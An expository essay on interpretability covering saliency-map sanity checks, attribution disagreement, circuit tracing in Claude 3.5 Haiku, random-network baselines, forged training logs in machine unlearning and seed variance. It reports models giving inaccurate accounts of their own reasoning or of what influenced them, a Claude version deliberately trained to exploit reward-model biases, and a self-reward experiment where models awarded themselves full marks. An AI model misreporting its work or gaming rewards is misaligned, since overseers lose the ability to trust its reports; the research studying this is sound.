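Saliency maps became popular partly because they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of whether the maps depended on what the model had learned.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. It used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Two methods passed: the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM.

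With integrated gradients, the signs of the credits became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of the bird in a test photograph remained visible. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies by the input. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero credit whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of the digit, and someone who saw only that map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

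The second test matters most for origin explanations. Both networks trained on the same images, but only the one with correct labels could learn what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. If a method produces nearly the same map for both, the map can't be evidence of what a network learned from its labels. Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights, which may not identify the training data.

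Conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contained more than one object, where only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), however, a new method called SplitLRP still produced maps that barely changed after randomisation. Their similarity before and after was about 0.99 on one measure and 1.00 on another, where 1 means no change. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) suggests that drawing the map loses some information. It compared the routes by which credit flows back through a network, and this comparison could distinguish trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked alike.

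In a more realistic experiment on the training data, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated either animal.

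The attributions hardly reflected this. Across five methods, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, even in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark in training explained 2% to 3%.

A method that gives high importance to an irrelevant watermark may still be explaining the network's decision correctly. The network may need to detect the watermark in order to discount it, and an unfamiliar bright patch may affect the output. But when Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, several methods gave the watermark less importance, although the pictures were the same and the networks did just as well. This is hard to explain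 if the importance maps mainly reflect what the networks do with the watermark.

### How far the methods agree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, the median rank correlations between methods widely treated as interchangeable were below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The taxonomy argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities, as the table of credits for 2a − 3b also shows. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to what methods substitute for absent features and how they count the joint effects of several features. Credits can also shift with the settings of a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), about detecting floods in radar images, describes how credits change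 with the way the software blanks out parts of an image.

Checking whether attribution scores predict what happens when someone changes a feature is a better test than agreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied this test to 116 features inside a language model. SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no significant correlation with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

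An explanation can do well on one test of whether it matches the model and badly on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three such tests. The first checks how well the credits predict changes in the output, the second whether the top-ranked features are enough on their own, and the third how much the output changes without them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. A gradient measures the response to tiny changes, whereas a user wants to know what would happen without a whole word. Deleting the word tests that directly, but it gives the model a kind of text that may not have appeared in its training data.

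Attributions also differ between models that give the same answers. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP credits was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model. For example, a tree-based model and a linear one might both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor might be prior convictions in one and age in the other. SHAP depends only on how a model maps inputs to outputs and on the background data, so two models that agreed on every possible input would get the same credits. These pairs agreed on the recorded cases but could still differ on the hypothetical inputs that SHAP constructs. The type of model is part of the training procedure, and an investigator has to train a second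 model of another type to find out how much it affects the credits.

Chance in training has a similar effect on some tasks. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on the same data with different seeds. On the task of telling sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", LRP gave almost the same explanation for every copy. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the only clue to the second class was the absence of "John". For that class, the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. LRP can assign relevance only to words in the text, so it could not assign any to the missing "John".

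### When a fixed model is the right assumption

Holding the model fixed is still reasonable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions a refused loan applicant who wants to strengthen the next application. That person will face the bank's current model, or one much like it, and cannot change how the bank trained it. It would help them to know that an income of £45,000 would be enough, but not that the threshold reflects defaults by earlier borrowers. One of the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations is to show what someone could change to get a better result from the current model.

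A ranking of features can still be unsuitable for deciding what to change. Suppose a score is highest at a = 4 and falls on either side. An applicant at 4 gets positive credit for a, because the average applicant is further from the peak, but raising a would lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some such questions, including what a person should change. They found that running the model many times on altered inputs can work better. A counterfactual search does this, and it tests the advice on the model that will make the decision.

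Following such advice can get an applicant approved without making them a safer borrower. For example, asking for a higher credit limit can improve someone's debt ratio but not their ability to repay. The advice may also no longer apply if the bank retrains its model before the applicant comes back.

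## What circuit-level explanations add and where they stop

Feature attribution can show that a word in the prompt mattered, but not what the model did with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution method would presumably give most of the credit to "capital" and "Dallas", but it could do so whether the model first identified the state as Texas or reproduced a similar sentence from its training text. To tell which happened, researchers look inside the network for a **circuit**, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

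### Finding the parts of a circuit

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read the list's meaning directly. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

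A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Leaving out a constant term, it approximates each list of activations **h** as a sum of patterns:

**h ≈ ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ**

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each z is the strength of that pattern for the current token. There are many more patterns than numbers in the list, often 32 times as many. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

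**‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|**

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the patterns *features*, but these are inside the model, unlike the words and pixels of the previous section. They usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. To follow a computation, researchers also need to know how one feature affects the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a successor called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the layers that process each token, using features that are mostly inactive, so it can replace those layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical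 token.

### Linking the parts and testing the links

The researchers then use the transcoder to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. The graph links the prompt's tokens to the active features, and the features to each other and to possible outputs. The strength of a link is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. A full graph can have millions of links, so software removes the less important features and links. The smaller graph typically has about a tenth of the features and explains about 80% as much of the behaviour as the full one. People then group related features by hand.

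The graph describes the stand-in, which may not work the same way as the original model. So the last step is to suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the Dallas prompt, with a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

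Feature attribution does not provide this causal evidence. LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered inputs, but replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt should produce "Sacramento" whether the model works out the state or has memorised both sentences. Changing the model's internal representation of the state, while leaving the city in the prompt unchanged, tests the intermediate step itself. The graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

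Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Some failures occur because the method takes as given how the model moves information between tokens. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the answer.

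The experiments are also coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The graph's predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

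Addition is one of the clearest cases, because researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They used the plots to correct some of their labels. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" after seeing it in ordinary text, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

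For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main kinds of computation running in parallel:

- **The last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the feature for that pair of endings, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It then activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
- **The rough size.** Other features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60. Together they activate a feature for a sum near 92.

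The two results meet in later layers. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model outputs 95.

The interventions largely supported this account. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did the opposite. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model confidently answer 98, as expected if it added 9 + 9 for the last digit and kept the rough size. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results therefore support the separation of the paths better than they support any exact rule for what happens when one path is disrupted.

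Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The part about 6 and 9 has some basis in the circuit, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum in place of the schoolbook carry. To check that the model had not switched methods for this conversation, the researchers traced the answer 95 again and found the same kinds of feature as before.

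The researchers traced the computation that produced 95 and tested it by intervention. They also read the model's report of that computation and compared it with the circuit. They did not directly examine how the model learned to add or how it learned to describe adding.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed its adding circuits during training without any such description to copy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is more cautious and says only that the mismatch between the model's explanation and its circuits "may reflect" this difference. This account of the mismatch's origin is plausible, since schoolbook explanations of carrying are common and descriptions of Claude's parallel paths did not exist. A direct test would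 remove worked explanations of addition from the data, retrain the model, and check whether its explanation changed while the circuit stayed the same.

### Models' reports of what influenced them

One conversation about arithmetic can't show how reliable such reports are in general. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of report on eleven leading models. They asked factual questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any supplied information their answer depended on.

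To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had rejected the suggestion, or gave the same answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out the cases in between.

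Each model's score was the average of two rates: how often it credited influential suggestions, and how often it correctly left the others uncredited. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements carried little information.

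Zhou and colleagues also trained models to make these reports by fine-tuning each one on its own responses, with only the final line corrected to match the results of the removal test. Scores for four open-weight models rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Fine-tuning with the same corrected lines shuffled among the examples left the score at chance, so the gain came from accurate labels, not practice with the format. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning raised accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74 but left accuracy in the final line at 0.50.

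Unlike the addition study, this experiment varies training and measures the effect on the model's reports. It shows that training on accurate labels can make reports more accurate, but it doesn't explain why the original models' reports were poor. The improvement was partly specific to what the training covered. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources, such as retrieved passages, less accurate.

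A model can correctly report how it would have behaved without the user's suggestion and still have no accurate account of its internal steps. Even a perfect report of this kind would be a decision explanation rather than an account of how training produced the answer, because the test changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed.

### What a verified circuit leaves open

Even if the account of 36 + 59 is entirely correct, it explains how fixed weights turn this prompt into 95, but not why training built a rough estimate and a table of last digits instead of a procedure that carries. Biderman and colleagues make the same complaint about most circuit research. Most of these studies also cover a single model, so they can't show whether another random seed would have produced the same circuit.

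The model's design does explain one part of the addition circuit. Before the cut-off that decides whether a feature is active, its input from two numbers a and b is a simple sum, s(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c. It follows that

**s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)**

because both sides contain the same terms. A feature that detects a sum of 5 has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the network therefore needs an intermediate step, and the table-like features provide it. This is a piece of an origin explanation, and it comes from the training procedure A, which includes the model's design, not from the data D. It rules out adding in one step, but does not decide between a rough estimate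 and a carry.

A circuit may not be the only correct account of the computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off one component doesn't change the output, so a researcher who switches off only B may conclude that A is the circuit, while one who switches off only A may conclude that it is B. Forcing either component to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an account based only on the other component can't explain. Better interventions can settle which components matter, but they don't explain why the network has two that do the same thing.

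### Plausible findings in untrained networks

Researchers need evidence that training produced a structure before they ask why it did. As described in the last section, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and randomised networks. Researchers can run the same check on tools for examining a model's internals.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was similar to the second but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. As a control,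 they fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, so that a token never had the same representation twice.

They trained sparse autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

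An untrained network can do this well because it still passes on which word it received. Many features in random networks responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers", which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these were still easy to describe, whereas features in the random models did not become more abstract with depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores fail to capture this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

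*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. For neural networks, *The Dead Salmons* proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones. With B random networks, of which k do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

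**p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)**

The experiments tested *probes*, simple models that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. They used 100 random networks for comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a sentence was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks.

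A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the later layers. On their own, these embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly better than the random versions. So training had put some geography into the later layers, but comparing the trained model with guessing would have exaggerated how much.

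Most recently, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. They either fixed some of its components at random values or kept its patterns close to random starting points. On activations from trained language models, such as Google's Gemma 2, these versions did nearly as well as normal ones:

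| Measure | Normal autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copied activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

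The last row of the table matters most for circuits, because a targeted edit is an intervention. If partly random features allow equally good edits, a successful edit is weak evidence that the researchers have found the units the model uses. This result does not overturn the addition study, which used transcoders and ran a more demanding test of whole chains of predicted effects. An untrained network also can't add, so it has no correct answers for such a circuit to explain. Even so, anyone who claims that a model *learned* a feature should show that the same method doesn't find something equally convincing in a random network.

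### Using circuits to look for origins

Circuits can still help with origin explanations, because researchers can use them to decide what to look for in the data. When Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for the feature that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9, they found it active in astronomical tables, accounts of costs and lists of academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

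References like this were fairly common in the public datasets the researchers examined, so predicting years in reference lists may have helped train the model to add. Someone who searched the training data only for arithmetic problems would have missed these examples. The circuit doesn't confirm this hypothesis, because the model could have learned to add from ordinary sums and then used the same features for references. Researchers would have to remove the references from the training data and retrain the model to test whether they contributed.

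A circuit can also suggest which stage of training produced a feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku has general "harmful request" features that are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. They take input from features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in text like that used for pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues infer that fine-tuning assembled the general concept from specific ones that the model already had. If so, a checkpoint from the end of pretraining should contain the specific features, and the general ones should be missing or much weaker.

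In another case, the researchers already knew part of the behaviour's origin, because Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. Features for those biases were active in every conversation, even when they were irrelevant, and received direct input from features that mark the user-and-assistant format. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning probably created this link because tying the goal to the assistant in general was the simplest solution. The circuit analysis found a link that the training plan did not specify, but the claim about simplicity is again a hypothesis about how training proceeded.

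## Why the finished weights do not reveal how they arose

The two regression datasets both led to a weight of 2. Research on *machine unlearning* gives reasons to think that different datasets could also produce the same weights in a much larger network, even one with billions of weights, which might seem to have room for a trace of every example. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance because someone has used their right under European privacy law to have their data erased. The straightforward way is to retrain without the data, but this is expensive, so developers have also tried adjusting the finished weights directly. They then have to convince other people that the adjusted model no longer depends on the erased data.

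### Different data, the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can establish from a model's weights whether particular data was used to train it. They compare training to building a Lego castle from bricks that friends have lent. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can hand over the other friend's spare brick without changing the castle. A builder who paints well can make any brick pass for someone else's. The equivalent for a trained model is *forging*, producing a false but plausible record of training that leaves out certain data.

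Forging is possible because a training program averages over the examples in a batch before it changes the weights. Two different batches with the same average produce the same change. Even single examples can be interchangeable. In the model y = θx, the squared error on an example (x, y) has the gradient 2x(θx − y). Suppose θ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1:

- The example (1, 3) gives 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4.
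- The example (2, 3) gives 2 × 2 × (2 − 3) = −4.

The examples (1, 3) and (2, 3) both move θ from 1 to 1.4, so a record that lists (2, 3) fits this step as well as the true record, which lists (1, 3). The same swap fails at the next step, because at θ = 1.4 the gradient is −3.2 for (1, 3) and −0.8 for (2, 3). A forger would then need a new substitute, such as (2, 3.6).

A training log normally contains the weights before each step, the batch and the settings. An auditor can recompute each step and check that the result is within a small distance ε of the next weights in the log. This tolerance is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently. To erase an example from the log, a forger replaces only the batches that contained it and keeps all the recorded weights. Since the auditor starts each check from those weights, small errors don't build up from one step to the next.

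Large batches make this easier. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single random example, the average over b examples has a variance of σ²/b around the mean update μ. It follows that

**P(distance from μ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)**

If σ²/ε² is 100, for example, a batch of 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of being at least ε away from the mean, and a batch of 10,000 has at most a 1% chance. Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so as batches grow, almost any two from the same source become interchangeable.

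Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, trained on a standard set of 60,000 images. They picked training steps whose batch had contained an image to be erased. For each step, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the recorded update. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged update was typically about 0.000001 from the recorded one. When they drew the replacements from a fixed set of only 1,000 images, the error was still below 0.0001.

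The same final weights, and even the same sequence of weights during training, can result from training with or without a particular example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure a developer followed, and that an outsider has to audit that procedure. An explanation of how a behaviour arose needs the same kind of evidence, because it also makes a claim about what happened during training.

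### How far forging reaches

Later researchers have questioned how practical forging is, and *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) summarises two of their replies. Baluta and colleagues showed that small rounding errors can grow over a training run, which makes it unrealistic to reproduce a model exactly from forged data. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does. An auditor who knows how large the ordinary errors are could use that difference to detect a forgery.

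Dixit and colleagues themselves ask how rare suitable replacements are. In the one-weight model at θ = 1, the examples with the same gradient as (1, 3) all satisfy y = x + 2/x. They form a curve, which has no area, so a randomly drawn example will practically never land on it. If the auditor tolerates an error of ε, the curve widens into a thin band, and halving ε halves the width of the band. For a wide class of models, Dixit and colleagues prove that the share of suitable examples shrinks at least as fast as

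**ε^((d − r)/2)**

Here d is the number of values that describe each example, and r is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the gradient. For linear regression r is 2, so with ten values per example the exponent is 4, and halving the tolerance divides the bound by 16. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

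That inference doesn't fit the digit experiment well, since its forged batches consisted of ordinary digits from the original collection. The two results are compatible because larger batches make forging easier at a fixed tolerance, while a stricter tolerance makes suitable batches rarer at a fixed batch size. Whether an auditor catches a forger depends on how strict the tolerance can be before honest logs also fail.

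All these replies apply to people who have a log to check. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has only the final weights, θ. The replies make it harder to pass off a false history, but they give no way to work out the true one from θ. Some substitutions also take no skill. Where near-copies of a web page survived Olmo 3's duplicate filter, one could replace another in the log with hardly any error.

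Forging does not show that the erased example had no effect, either. The forger selects each replacement because it has the same effect as the example it replaces. Ordinary retraining without the example would draw its batches at random and might well produce different weights. Dixit and colleagues mention this as a motive for forging, since a developer who likes the current model may not want to risk a different one. A sound test of an origin explanation therefore runs the normal training procedure on the changed data, rather than asking only whether some sequence of batches from that data could have led to the same weights.

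### The same data, different models

Knowing only the data and the training procedure is also not enough to infer the finished weights. Two Olmo 3 midtraining runs that differed only in their random seed ended about 3 points apart on a mathematics test. Runs can also differ in what the model is like, not only in how well it scores.

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes an extreme case. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, 60 times by reinforcement learning. Each run started from the same weights and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. The reward for each answer was a number from 0 to 9 that the model chose after answering. In 30 runs, Zhong asked the model what reward it wanted to give itself, and in the other 30, what reward it would give the answer.

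Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and always denied having feelings. After training, all 60 versions differed from it to some degree. Some claimed to be other models, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. One produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks. Many claimed feelings or consciousness, although Zhong warns that many had simply begun to answer "yes" to any question.

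Since the starting weights and prompts were the same, the runs probably diverged because the model's randomly sampled answers differed. The set-up could magnify a small difference, because a model that happened to reward one style would produce more of it and then rate that style again. Zhong calls the work a toy project. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a test program or a separate model usually assigns the reward, which should keep runs more alike. The 60 runs show how much models can diverge by chance under permissive conditions, but they do not establish how much runs usually diverge.

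Seeds also affect what researchers find inside a model. Biderman and colleagues review several such results:

- Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms were consistent, but the individual neurons that took part in them changed considerably.
- Rivière and Trott studied how models work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. The layers that contained the most important components varied with the seed.
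- Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their own random starting values differ.

A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" therefore probably describes only one training run. A claim about what this kind of training produces has to describe something that recurs across runs, such as the general mechanism.

### Explaining a behaviour that training produces only sometimes

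If a behaviour appears under some seeds but not others, the data and the procedure don't determine it. They determine how often it appears:

**P(B | D, A) = the share of seeds r for which the model A(D, r) shows behaviour B**

An origin explanation can say that certain data raised the share of trained models that show a behaviour. Suppose that 30% of models trained on D insult users when they lose an argument, compared with 10% of models trained on D′, which is D without a collection of forum quarrels. Including the quarrels tripled the probability of this behaviour. They were neither necessary nor sufficient for it, because some models trained without them insult users and most models trained with them do not.

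Comparing one run on each dataset would be a poor way to discover this. The probability that only the model trained on D is insulting is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and that only the other one is insulting is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In the remaining 66% of cases, both models behave alike and the quarrels appear to make no difference. With 100 runs on each dataset, the counts would typically be around 30 ± 5 and 10 ± 3, and the effect would be clear. Nobody trains a leading model 100 times, so such estimates have to come from smaller models or shorter stages of training.

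A probability may not satisfy someone who has been insulted by one particular model. In principle the outcome can be explained further, because θ = A(D, r) has a single result once r includes every chance event in the run. But "the seed was 42" is not a useful explanation, because it gives no reason to expect any particular result from seed 43, or from seed 42 with slightly different data. As Biderman and colleagues point out, researchers who average over seeds are choosing to treat the details of individual runs as noise. That choice suits a developer who wants to know what a training recipe tends to produce. To explain why two runs turned out differently, a researcher has to examine what happened during training.

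In The Gradient, Saphra gives an example from her own research. Her co-authors had repeatedly fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds, and the finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled unfamiliar texts differently. The team suspected that the runs had entered separate *basins*, regions of possible weights from which further training rarely escapes. But the finished models were also consistent with one cluster consisting of slow runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints from during training helped distinguish these explanations. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, so runs could get stuck, although some moved to the better cluster.

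### Checkpoints as evidence

More broadly, Saphra objects to what she calls "interpretability creationism", the habit of explaining a model from its final state alone. She gives the example of birds that raise cuckoo chicks. For centuries Europeans thought such a bird was a gracious host, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history made it clear that the bird was being tricked. People can make up an equally appealing but mistaken story about a structure in a trained network. The structure may be a leftover or a side effect of training, or it may have been needed for something that developed later, as sensitivity to light had to come before complex eyes. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints, which adds little work if the developer has released them.

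In the mid-2010s, neurons that respond to a single class, such as pictures of dogs, looked like a promising way to understand image classifiers because each seemed to have one clear job. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that this selectivity damaged performance. According to Biderman and colleagues, Ranadive and others explained the result in 2023 by showing that the selective neurons were left over from early training.

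Other structures appear suddenly. An *induction head* is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Varga" and "Ottoline" appears again, an induction head makes "Varga" more likely. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that these components form abruptly early in training, at about the time models become much better at using examples in their prompts. But later research found that the ability to learn from a prompt can disappear as training continues, and that models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised in their weights.

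Two changes that happen at the same time during training may have a common cause, rather than one causing the other. Saphra, who insists that causal claims require interventions, accepts that claims based on observing a training run may need experiments too. Similarly, biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise.

Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2024. They had noticed that the components of language models that pass information between words suddenly develop structure that reflects grammar, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. If the structure contributes to the ability, changing when the structure appears should also affect the ability. They changed the timing and, as Biderman and colleagues report, confirmed that the structure brings on the later jump. In the notation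 used for origin explanations, they changed the procedure A. The result supports one causal link inside the run, from structure to ability, but does not show which texts in D made the structure worth learning.

Most of this evidence is several years old and comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. More recent work suggests that researchers could easily overlook such events in larger runs. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that a smooth curve of average error can hide sudden breakthroughs in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers separate the error by type of example. Anyone who picks checkpoints by looking for kinks in the overall curve would miss these breakthroughs.

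### Predicting a run and explaining it

Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress in a science of training. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already forecast a model's average error well from its size and computing budget.

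Prediction works less well for particular behaviours. One open question is which passages a language model will be able to recite word for word. Checkpoints from partway through a large model's training predict this better than fully trained smaller models do, presumably because the checkpoints share some of the large model's history. Even so, Biderman and an earlier group of colleagues judged their forecasts inadequate. They had also guessed that a model would memorise texts from late in training more readily than earlier ones. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later experiments with better methods found one.

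Predicting how a model's weights will change may explain very little about why they change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined 8 models and 7 training algorithms and found that one dominant pattern in the weight changes accounted for over 99% of the gains in reasoning and developed along a nearly straight path. By extending this path from early checkpoints, the researchers could skip much of the training, making it up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The method predicts where the weights will go but does not identify which examples or rewards send them there. Biderman and colleagues likewise regard their three signs as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

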